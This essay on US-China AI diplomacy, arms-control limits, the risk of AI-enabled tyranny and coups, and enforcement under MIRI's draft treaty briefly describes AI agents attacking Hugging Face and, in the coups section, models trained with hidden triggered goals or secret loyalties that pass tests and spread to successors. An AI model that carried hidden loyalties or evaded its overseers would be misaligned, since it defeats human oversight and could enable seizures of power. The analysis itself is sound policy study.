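The two governments have been more active on AI than on warheads. Before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, US officials led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice-Premier He Lifeng that the countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese wrote "AI". The White House said the two sides had agreed on the American term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

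Yang (2026) points out in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that, for now, the channel seems to be an open line between Bessent and He with no standing technical staff. The published texts don't define "incident". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

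US and Chinese defence officials held separate talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November, at the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, Beijing suspended their existing line in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the two sides used it little after agreeing in November 2023 to restore it. A country that suspends contact in protest is likely to do so when the other side most needs to reach it.

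Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Bessent's wording also left the scope unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions". An army that let a drone choose which truck to attack would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor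 it.

The nuclear version of this promise is somewhat firmer. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing. Trump says Xi plans to attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be Trump and Xi's fourth meeting of 2026 and another chance to put the wider understanding in writing.

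### Neither government wants to slow down

After Amodei called for slower AI development in September, Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, told him the United States had to beat China, and dismissed the fear of an AI takeover as a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen he told other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

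China's foreign ministry was equally unreceptive to Amodei. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He elaborated the next day, saying that China puts equal emphasis on development and security, wants stronger safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control, and regards the UN as the main channel for global governance (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). On 2 December Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (South China Morning Post, cited in Faisal, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, 2026).

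Taken at face value, these statements mean that both governments prefer a race to a joint halt. But they are weak evidence of what either would accept in a negotiation, because a government hoping for concessions would be unlikely to start by announcing that it wanted to stop. China's public position also leaves more room for a deal than Trump's does. Mint reports that China's new safety framework stresses watching for AI progress that humans might be unable to control.

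Beijing objects more sharply to rules that would keep China behind. Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI. The suspicion has some basis. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent says the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A halt on these terms could look to Chinese officials a lot like the Baruch Plan.

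### Why a hotline is not arms control

The dialogue, the channel and the military understanding are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental war. Arms control, by contrast, limits what the parties may build or keep. A War on the Rocks analysis (2026) of the September agreement points out that it does not restrain either country's AI development, change the balance between them, or include any means of verification or enforcement. In the game, the agreement changes none of the payoffs. At most, regular contact might make each side slightly more willing to believe that the other would keep a later agreement.

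Such measures can still prevent a war. Washington and Moscow set up their direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Americans used it to avoid misunderstandings during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. An AI channel could also help avoid misunderstandings. If runaway agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need to explain quickly that it had not ordered an attack. A government that had ordered one would also deny it, so the channel would be much more useful if the two sides agreed beforehand what evidence the caller should provide, such as the agents' activity logs.

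Confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement meant to make military activity less alarming. War on the Rocks warns that talks can become an end in themselves.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that a treaty with real limits was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reports. War on the Rocks gives several reasons: AI is dual-use, so cheating is hard to detect; states don't want to disclose what their systems can do; and nobody knows how large the military advantages will be. Governments usually respond to this kind of uncertainty by keeping their options open, though it could also be a reason to want limits, since no country can be sure of winning. The country that thinks it's ahead has the least reason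 to accept them.

### Holdouts and changes of government

The game has only two players, but a worldwide regime would need many more. The NPT has survived with four nuclear-armed states outside it, because a bomb doesn't give North Korea or Pakistan power over everyone else. If MIRI is right, a superintelligence might give one state that power, or take it for itself. A treaty against superintelligence would therefore need to do much better than the NPT and include every state capable of building one.

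The United States and China could put heavy pressure on a country that refused to join, because they and a few allies control most of the supply of AI chips. Pressure would work less well on a country that already had enough chips for a large training run. A holdout could also download an existing open-weight model and train it further. Many Chinese models are open-weight, and Yang reports that Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models.

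Even the founding members might leave. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But Trump has about two years left in office. A ratified treaty would bind his successors more firmly than his friendship with Xi would, though perhaps not for long. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, the latter after accusing Russia of violating it.

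Frequent changes of government are a serious problem for a halt that may have to last for decades. Suppose it must last 40 years, and that in each of ten presidential terms there is a 10 per cent chance that the United States leaves. The halt then survives American politics with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent,

before anyone considers China. The real chances wouldn't be constant. A halt that had lasted 20 years might be hard to abandon because people had got used to it, or easy to abandon because they had forgotten why it began.

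An election could also bring in a government that wants a halt. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House, wrote that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reports. Trump's Republicans had just lost ground in the midterm elections. Voters may have had reasons unrelated to AI, but American policy in 2029 could be very different from Trump's.

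### Would a disaster change minds?

MIRI hopes that an alarming near miss could create the missing political will for a treaty. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, is more pessimistic, and told VOA that deadly AI mistakes would keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

Past shocks have produced agreements quickly, but mostly narrow ones. Within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow had agreed on a direct communications line and a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but neither agreement required them to give up any warheads. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on notifying one another of nuclear accidents within five months. The AI incidents of 2026 have had a similar effect so far. Less than three months after OpenAI's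 agents attacked Hugging Face, Washington and Beijing had an incident channel and American companies had a voluntary accord, but there was no limit on development. This is only a weak test of what a shock can produce, since the attack did far less damage than Chernobyl.

Even a much worse disaster might not lead to a halt. If it convinced leaders that the winner of a race could not control the AI it had built, it would raise *r* in the earlier example and lower the payoff from racing alone. But leaders could instead conclude that they needed more powerful AI. The bombing of Hiroshima showed Stalin what atomic weapons could do, and within weeks he had made his own bomb programme an emergency priority. If an AI system shut down a country's power grid and its leaders blamed a rival, they would probably want stronger AI as soon as possible. Their response would depend heavily on whether investigators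 could show both governments what had happened.

The disaster would also have to frighten leaders without destroying their ability to respond, and it might still come too late. Governments can't count on such a disaster, but they can prepare for one. Negotiators finished the Chernobyl convention so quickly partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on the same subject the year before. Detailed work on verification and treaty texts could be just as useful after an AI disaster, because diplomats might have only a few months of public attention, which would not be enough time to work out how to count chips.

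## Could a control regime become a lasting global tyranny?

A treaty that could hold AI back for decades, despite cheating and changes of government, would need strong institutions. Later rulers might use those institutions for their own purposes. If they used them to rule everyone permanently, the treaty would have caused an existential catastrophe, even if it had also prevented human extinction.

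The worst outcome of this kind is stable totalitarianism. A totalitarian government tries to control nearly all of life, including people's work and beliefs, whereas an ordinary dictator mostly wants people to stay out of politics. Totalitarianism is stable if the government can stay in power indefinitely.

Bostrom uses the broader term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top that can defeat any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a tyranny, a democratic world state or a dominant AI system. A treaty that only limited AI chips would not create one, because its members would keep their own armies and decide all other matters themselves. People who fear such a treaty think it could grow into a singleton, and that nobody could remove that singleton if it turned out to be bad.

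### What has ended totalitarian regimes

The economist Bryan Caplan examines this danger in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He asks whether the Nazi, Soviet and Maoist regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. The table adapts a list of checks on such regimes that he takes from George Orwell's novel *1984*, and adds ways a world government or advanced AI could remove each one.

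| Check on the regime | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat by outsiders | Nazi Germany in 1945; the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in 1979 | A world government with no rival armies |
| Succession | Deng Xiaoping's reforms after Mao's death | Longer lives for rulers, or an AI system that goes on enforcing a dead ruler's orders |
| Defection or loss of faith among the elite | The Soviet Union under Gorbachev | No freer countries to compare with, and AI systems in place of officials |
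| Revolt | Romania in 1989 | Surveillance that finds the organisers, and robot soldiers that never refuse to fire |

Caplan thinks revolt mattered least. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform came later, when conditions were better and new leaders no longer wanted to accept the human suffering. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and Caplan thinks he could have ruled for life if he had fought fewer wars. Only a few such regimes have existed, though, and Caplan counts the linked collapses of the Soviet bloc as roughly one case.

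The main weakness Caplan finds in totalitarian regimes is succession. A regime lasts only if each new generation of leaders believes in it, but senior officials can lose that belief when they see that people in freer countries are richer and happier. The regime can cut off contact, as North Korea has, but then it falls behind its rivals and may become easy to conquer. A totalitarian world government would avoid this problem because its officials would see no better society, and no rival could overtake it if it stagnated. He thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in *1984*, would also be more stable than the twentieth century was.

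Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would make such regimes last longer, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid. East Germany's collapse supports this view. By 1989 the country's secret police, the Stasi, had about one full-time employee for every 180 citizens, yet the regime fell within months once its leaders had lost their nerve and Moscow had made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue it. Surveillance of the public does little to expose sceptics at the top. He worries more about brain scans, genetic screening and drugs that could keep sceptics out of the ruling party.

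AI weakens this reassurance, because it could do the officials' work as well as watch them. At the Stasi's ratio of staff to population, policing the whole world would take about 45 million employees, any of whom might defect. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how a ruler might put an AI system in charge of the army and police and have it keep multiple copies of itself, with error correction, so that its goals never changed. That would solve the succession problem more completely than anything in Caplan's chapter. But the ruler would have to align the AI system well enough for it to stay loyal for centuries, which nobody knows how to do.

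A lasting tyranny might also be bad at preventing other disasters. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to pass on bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Such states can mobilise resources quickly for a danger their leaders take seriously, as Stalin did to build an atomic bomb, but a tyranny accepted for protection from AI might fail to notice other dangers.

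### How likely is it?

Caplan gives a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. If the number of independent countries never falls, his estimate drops to 0.1 per cent. If it falls to one, the estimate rises to 25 per cent. If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, his estimate is 3 per cent with parents free to use it as they like and 10 per cent with extensive government regulation.

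He admits that all this involves guesswork, but the numbers show how much of his worry is about world government. If *p* is the probability that the number of countries falls to one, and the cases in between are ignored, then

25*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 5, so *p* ≈ 0.2.

He therefore seems to put the chance of a single world government within a thousand years at about one in five. Since he wrote, the trend has been slightly away from unification. South Sudan became independent in 2011, and in 2020 Britain left the European Union, his main example of countries gradually merging.

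The 25 per cent figure is for a world with one country. An AI treaty would leave nearly 200, so the increase from 0.1 to 25 per cent is not an estimate of how much a treaty would raise the risk. The 25 per cent might also include worlds that a tyrant had united by conquest. Caplan would give those cases little weight, since he thinks a world government will begin democratically or not at all, but someone who disagrees should attribute less of the 25 per cent to unification itself.

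The estimate from 80,000 Hours covers roughly the next century. It multiplies three probabilities: 25 per cent that technology makes permanent rule possible, 25 per cent that someone tries to use it that way, and 5 per cent that they succeed. The result is

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.3 per cent.

This is closer to Caplan's estimate than it looks. Spread evenly over ten centuries, his 5 per cent would be about 0.5 per cent per century. But he expects world government to take a few centuries, so he would presumably put this century's risk lower.

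80,000 Hours stresses that a lasting global tyranny would require several unlikely steps, and that the last number is low partly because other people would resist. The second number, the chance that someone would try to make their rule permanent if it became possible, seems too low. Many rulers have tried to stay in power for life, and about half the world's countries are autocracies, so it would be surprising if nobody tried. Raising that number to 90 per cent would bring the overall estimate to about 1.1 per cent.

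Only one of the four routes that 80,000 Hours considers begins with an institution for managing global risks. In the other three, a state conquers its rivals with AI, someone uses AI to overthrow a democracy, or a dictator makes his rule permanent in one large country. The 0.3 per cent therefore averages over many futures with no control regime, and does not estimate how much danger such a regime would add. The danger would be higher in futures where governments had built one.

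### From AI regulation to tyranny

To become a world tyranny, an AI agency would probably have to gain a monopoly on computing power, expand its monitoring, become impossible to leave, and come under the control of someone who wanted to rule. These stages need not happen in this order, and an agency could stop at any of them.

No one has anything close to a monopoly on computing power, and whether a treaty would create one depends on its design. MIRI's draft agreement would leave chips with their owners, while the pooled-compute plan would transfer them to the organisation. A tyrant who captured MIRI's regime would gain a register of chips, information about AI researchers and the power to refuse permission for training, but no superintelligence, because the regime would have kept everyone from building one. If he captured the pooled compute instead, he would have the best AI in the world,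 and nobody else would own anything comparable.

There are good reasons to expect the monitoring to widen. Caplan gives the example of a world environmental agency. Since nearly all economic activity affects the environment, an agency powerful enough to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. AI's effects are at least as widespread. An agency that began by monitoring training runs could reasonably ask to supervise chip design, then university research, and then the use of finished models, honestly citing a loophole each time.

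A formal right to leave might not help much. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice, and North Korea used that right. But MIRI's draft is meant to prevent superintelligence everywhere, so a country that left would face the same export controls and sanctions as any other outsider. In practice, a government could leave only if it also gave up frontier AI. This is a loss of freedom, but well short of what Caplan fears, because the country could still hold elections, publish newspapers and show people elsewhere that a freer life is possible.

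The evidence is weakest for capture. No international agency has taken over its member states, and none has had the army to do it. Governments have, however, misused agencies for smaller purposes. Interpol's constitution bars it from political cases, but Russia and other authoritarian states have used its wanted notices to pursue critics abroad. An AI agency's director could perhaps falsify a report or favour one country, but would need soldiers, or robots that did the same work, to rule the world.

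The governments in charge of the agency are a more plausible danger than its staff. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would control the council that sets the limits. If both became totalitarian, they could deny advanced chips to everyone else while each used the AI it already had to control its own population. This would resemble Orwell's world of a few stable tyrannies more than a world state. It seems unlikely, because American democracy would have to collapse and two rivals would have to cooperate for a long time, but no one would have to seize the agency by force.

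Caplan concedes that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without decisive action. But he thinks that people who believe this are often wrong, and that totalitarian movements have thrived by claiming that only great sacrifices can avert a grave danger. In a 2008 Econlib blog post, he warned that turning to world government to handle catastrophic risks could easily lead to something worse. His warning applies to anyone who wants emergency powers, but whether superintelligence is dangerous has to be judged on separate evidence.

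### Cameras on everyone

Bostrom's vulnerable-world paper describes the extreme case, a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around their neck. The tag would continuously upload encrypted sound and video, and AI software would interpret the wearer's movements and the objects nearby. If something looked suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station would review the recording and could question the wearer or send the police. People could take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors.

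Bostrom calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, authorities could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of its economic output. With today's population of about 8.2 billion, the bill would be

8.2 billion × $140 ≈ $1.15 trillion a year,

which is still roughly 1 per cent. The scheme would also need surprisingly few people. Suppose the software wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day and an officer needed ten minutes to check each alarm. That makes 8.2 million alarms and about 1.4 million hours of work, or 170,000 officers on eight-hour shifts. The Stasi employed more than half that number for a country of 16 million.

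Bostrom deliberately chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the other ways a government could use the system. He warned that building the means for "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even if its builders never intend to use it that way. He suggested requiring several independent parties to approve the system before it could operate, and showing officials only the information they needed. 80,000 Hours thinks it is a mistake to portray him as advocating a surveillance state.

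Thierer rejects both global bans and mass surveillance as "unworkable and unwise". His practical objection is strong, because global surveillance would need every government to cooperate. If it covered 90 per cent of people, 820 million would remain outside. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, as in Bostrom's example of easy nuclear weapons, about 820 such people would be unmonitored. The 7.4 billion people under surveillance would have given up their privacy without becoming safe, and their governments would still have the recordings.

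Thierer accepts that precaution may be necessary for pervasive automated policing that uses facial recognition. Caplan wants individuals to be free to use new technology and governments to face heavy scrutiny. Both would put the strictest limits on the state, which is sensible if the main danger is tyranny but less helpful if a private laboratory could build something that nobody can control.

### From data centres to people

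No serious proposal for an AI treaty includes freedom tags. Inspectors would work in data centres, and most people would never meet one. But the same chips process what users type into chatbots, so an inspector who could read all of a data centre's traffic could also read private conversations. Tools that report only whether a job was training or ordinary use would avoid most of this problem, if inspectors could trust them.

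Under MIRI's draft, governments would also have to monitor AI researchers directly to enforce its limits on research. If they tracked 50,000 researchers, that would be about one person in 160,000 worldwide. The monitoring could weigh heavily on those researchers, and governments could misuse the list, but a society that does this is very different from one in which everyone wears a camera.

Falling compute needs could narrow that difference. A top gaming graphics card does AI arithmetic at very roughly a fifth of the speed of an H100, so MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall by a factor of 80 to equal one such card. This would take about four years at the rate of algorithmic progress that MIRI assumes, and just over one year at the highest of the recent estimates. To keep the same protection, an agency would then have to monitor computers in millions of homes. Inspectors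 could not cover that many homes, so the agency would probably want monitoring software on the machines, reports from internet providers and records of who had bought which hardware.

Each reduction in the limit would look like routine maintenance, and the officials who made it would be following the treaty. Nobody would have to propose mass surveillance. This is the most plausible way for a well-meant regime to become oppressive, and it doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions until late in the process.

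The agency could avoid monitoring home computers by leaving the limit alone and letting the treaty lose its force. Otherwise it would depend on MIRI's research restrictions, which protect ordinary people's privacy but reduce the freedom of a small profession. If the restrictions worked poorly, officials would face the same choice a few years later, when home computers could support more dangerous capabilities and the argument for monitoring them would be stronger.

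### Whether having no regime is worse

MIRI replies that a world without a treaty would be in greater danger of tyranny. Scher and colleagues expect that, on the present course, a private company will build superintelligence with little public oversight, perhaps in partnership with a government. If the company managed to align it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history and could make their rule permanent. A halt would prevent this and give governments time to prepare.

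The reply holds only if the superintelligence obeys someone. MIRI mainly argues that developers are not on track to achieve this. If MIRI is right, the company's leaders would lose control along with everyone else. The reply is therefore most persuasive to people who are more optimistic about alignment than MIRI is, because they have less reason to fear extinction and more reason to worry about who would control the superintelligence.

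Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examined how a few people, or even one, could use AI to seize a country. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, which goes far beyond the systems of 2025. They identify three dangers:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey them alone.
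- Someone, most likely the head of an AI company, could build secret loyalties into systems that other people trust.
- A few people could keep the most powerful abilities for themselves.

The first would remove an old check on power. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds or support a coup, but military robots could be built to obey such orders. The new ruler could later replace even the human allies who had helped him.

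Secret loyalties could spread undetected from one generation of AI to the next. Suppose a chief executive tells the AI systems that do most of his company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation does the same for its successors. An army later buys robots that run on one of these models. The robots pass the army's tests and obey its generals until he stages a coup. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they meet a certain trigger, but Davidson and colleagues consider today's versions basic and easy to discover.

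Exclusive access matters because AI could widen a leader's advantage very quickly. In forthcoming work, Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three recent years. A company four months ahead might then have abilities that nobody else could match or even audit. If the estimate is anywhere near right, a lead wouldn't have to last very long to be dangerous. That would weaken Caplan's argument that it is highly implausible for any country to keep a technological breakthrough to itself for long enough to subdue the world, because modern communications spread ideas so fast.

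A coup in the leading AI country could become a world tyranny, since its new rulers might dominate other states and use AI to stay in power indefinitely. This argument gives MIRI's reply a good deal of support because it shows in some detail how tyranny could come about without any international regulator, and most of the steps involve things companies and armies already want to do.

Davidson and colleagues also argue that putting all frontier AI work into a single project would increase the risk of a coup. Outsiders would lack the expertise to check its systems for secret loyalties, the project would have less reason to share its best capabilities, and a hidden flaw would affect every government department that relied on it. They recommend avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. They were writing mainly about a national project, but a global regulator that followed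 the pooled-compute plan would create the same problem worldwide.

MIRI's halt avoids this problem at first, because it stops the dangerous systems instead of gathering them in one place. But the problem may return when the restrictions are lifted, since one of the conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting them is a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. After a halt lasting decades, that project might be the only one of its kind, and inspectors who had never worked with frontier systems would have to judge whether it was hiding anything.

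MIRI's comparison also leaves out a middle course. Davidson and colleagues think countermeasures could reduce the risk of a coup to very low levels without a halt. They want companies to audit models for secret loyalties and share their AI capabilities with several independent parties, and governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. Even so, a fair comparison would set MIRI's treaty, with its safeguards, against national development with safeguards like these. A halt would probably still protect better against a coup by an AI company, if it held. It is much less clear which course would leave governments with less power over their citizens.

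In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom raised the possibility that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does, since it could stop a would-be conqueror early. Caplan answered that a democracy can decay, and that a world democracy would have no free countries outside it to act as a safety valve. His argument is strong against a full world state, but an agency that inspected chips and left governments independent would mostly preserve that safety valve. This is a good reason to give the agency no other functions.

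### Do safeguards last?

MIRI suggests limiting abuse through narrow powers, control by several countries and transparency. Scher and colleagues point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans, inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research. These precedents show that a democracy can have such powers without becoming a tyranny, but they are less reassuring about whether the powers stay narrow.

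The International Atomic Energy Agency is the most encouraging case. It has inspected nuclear sites for more than sixty years without trying to govern anyone. Its powers did grow after inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme, but the additional protocol its board approved in 1997 gives them wider access only in countries that accept it, about 140 so far. The agency has no troops and can't punish violators, only report them to the Security Council. It also holds little that a tyrant would want. Its record is therefore good evidence about an AI inspectorate, but poor evidence about an organisation with custody of the world's best AI.

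International control didn't prevent abuse of another inspection body, the UN Special Commission, which searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used its inspections as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. Sharing control among several countries makes it harder for one to use an agency this way, particularly if rivals have to inspect together, as Americans and Chinese would under MIRI's draft. But if either country can veto every change, it can also block a reform that would limit the agency's powers.

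National surveillance laws have a worse record. In 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the US Congress made it easier for investigators to demand records relevant to terrorism cases. From 2006 a secret court allowed the National Security Agency to use this power to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, nearly all of whom had no connection to terrorism. The public learned of this only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked a court order. A government oversight board later found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

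A smaller case occurred in Britain, where ministers had defended a surveillance law of 2000 largely as a way to fight terrorism and serious crime. In 2008 a local council used it to follow a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. A tribunal ruled against the council in 2010, and Parliament later required councils to get a magistrate's approval for such surveillance.

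In both countries, officials used a power well beyond the purpose that had justified it. Courts, journalists and legislators eventually resisted, and neither country became totalitarian. A world agency might have no free press of its own and no voters to answer to, so member states would have to correct it. About half of those states are autocracies, which may not object to more surveillance.

Expiry dates have a mixed record. The American power over records was due to lapse at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it until March 2020. The expiry date didn't stop the abuse, but it forced legislators to vote on the power repeatedly, and after Snowden's leak they could end it by doing nothing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also had a fixed term at first, set at 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and countries without nuclear weapons used the occasion to extract new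 promises on disarmament.

An AI halt with an expiry date could end just when it was most needed, since any member that wanted to resume racing could refuse to renew it. But the parts of a treaty don't all have to expire together. Limits on large data centres could be permanent, while the power to track researchers or inspect small computers could lapse every few years unless national parliaments voted to keep it. Officials who wanted to extend their monitoring to people's homes would then have to ask for that power openly, and ask again at each renewal.

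## Could enforcement or a long halt cause a greater catastrophe?

Renewal votes can limit what inspectors do to ordinary citizens, but they don't settle what treaty members may do to a country that builds a forbidden system anyway. If that country has nuclear weapons, stopping it by force could start a war as bad as the disaster the treaty was meant to prevent. Even a halt that everyone obeyed could do serious harm by holding back useful technology or by ending badly.

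### Force as a last resort

Article XII of MIRI's draft agreement, "Protective Actions", would let any member act to stop a state or anyone else if credible evidence shows that they are building superintelligence or are about to. The member could, for instance, sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that the threat is so large and fast that self-defence may mean striking first. Many international lawyers would object, because a training run is not an "armed attack", the term Article 51 uses.

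Under the article, members must try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council before attacking, except in emergencies. An attack must be necessary and proportionate, and must spare civilians where practical. Nobody may use it as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. The attacker must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action.

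These safeguards have gaps. The draft doesn't require the Council to approve an attack beforehand, and because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. The promise not to retaliate binds only members of the agreement. A country that leaves must give a year's notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters, and it can still be attacked if it later tries to build superintelligence.

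MIRI presents all this as a way to avoid war. Governments that understood the danger might attack a rival's project even without a treaty, and the draft treaty gives them inspections, a procedure for disputes and an orderly way to withdraw. Scher and colleagues say they included the use of force because a clear threat deters better than a vague one and written rules make the power harder to misuse.

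Yudkowsky had made a blunter version of the argument in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He wanted governments to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, even at some risk of nuclear war, but he didn't propose a nuclear attack. Thierer overstates the proposal when he says Yudkowsky suggested air strikes on data centres, "potentially even with nuclear weapons". But Thierer's objection still applies. He warns that attempts to control AI could create more serious risks than the ones they address, including hostilities between nations.

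### How a strike could escalate

Suppose American intelligence finds signs of a very large training run in a nuclear-armed country that never joined the agreement. Sanctions usually take months to have any effect. On the earlier assumptions for the H100, 100,000 chips would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days, and a million chips would complete it in three. Under the draft, the country would have no duty to explain the run or admit inspectors. A member would have five days to explain suspicious activity and would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council calling for an inspection. That could be fast enough for the 29-day run but not for the three-day one.

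The United States might begin with a cyberattack on another country's AI project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so the project could be running again within days. The attack might also spread to a power grid or a hospital. If the cyberattack failed, the next step would be a missile strike. The other government couldn't be sure whether a strike on one data centre was the start of a larger attack, particularly if that data centre also handled military data. It might hit American data centres or bases in return, and each side would then have a reason to use its remaining weapons before it lost them.

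In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney discuss a Chinese attack on an American AI project. They point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they think a missile strike would probably be even more dangerous. They also think the danger might deter China, since its leaders could decide they would rather risk an American superintelligence than a nuclear war. In that case, enforcement would neither cause a war nor stop the project.

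A rough calculation shows how good a strike would have to be. Let *c* be the chance that the project will cause an existential catastrophe if nobody attacks it, allowing for the possibility that the intelligence is wrong. Let *s* be the chance that the strike prevents this, and *w* the chance that the strike leads to nuclear war. If the two disasters are about equally bad, the strike reduces the total risk only when

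*c* × *s* > *w*.

If *c* is 10 per cent and *s* is one half, the chance of nuclear war has to be below 5 per cent. A strike that only delays the project has a much lower *s*, because the project may still succeed later. But someone who thinks humanity would recover from a nuclear war and not from a hostile superintelligence can accept a higher *w*. This is probably why Yudkowsky's position seems reasonable to people who share his estimate of the danger and reckless to almost everyone else.

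### What preventive strikes have achieved

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes several times, with mixed results. In 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Iraq then expanded its secret work on enriching uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Israel also destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it.

Scher and colleagues cite three other cases as precedents. One is Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used to wreck many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010. Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium. Another is Operation Desert Fox, a four-day bombing campaign in December 1998 after Iraq obstructed UN inspectors. The inspectors left before the bombing, and Iraq kept them out for nearly four years.

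The third is the attack on Iran in June 2025. Israel bombed many of its nuclear sites, and nine days later the United States joined in, partly to disable the buried enrichment plant at Fordow. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, but a ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days. Estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to about two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The strikes didn't settle the dispute, since the United States later went to war with Iran on a much larger scale.

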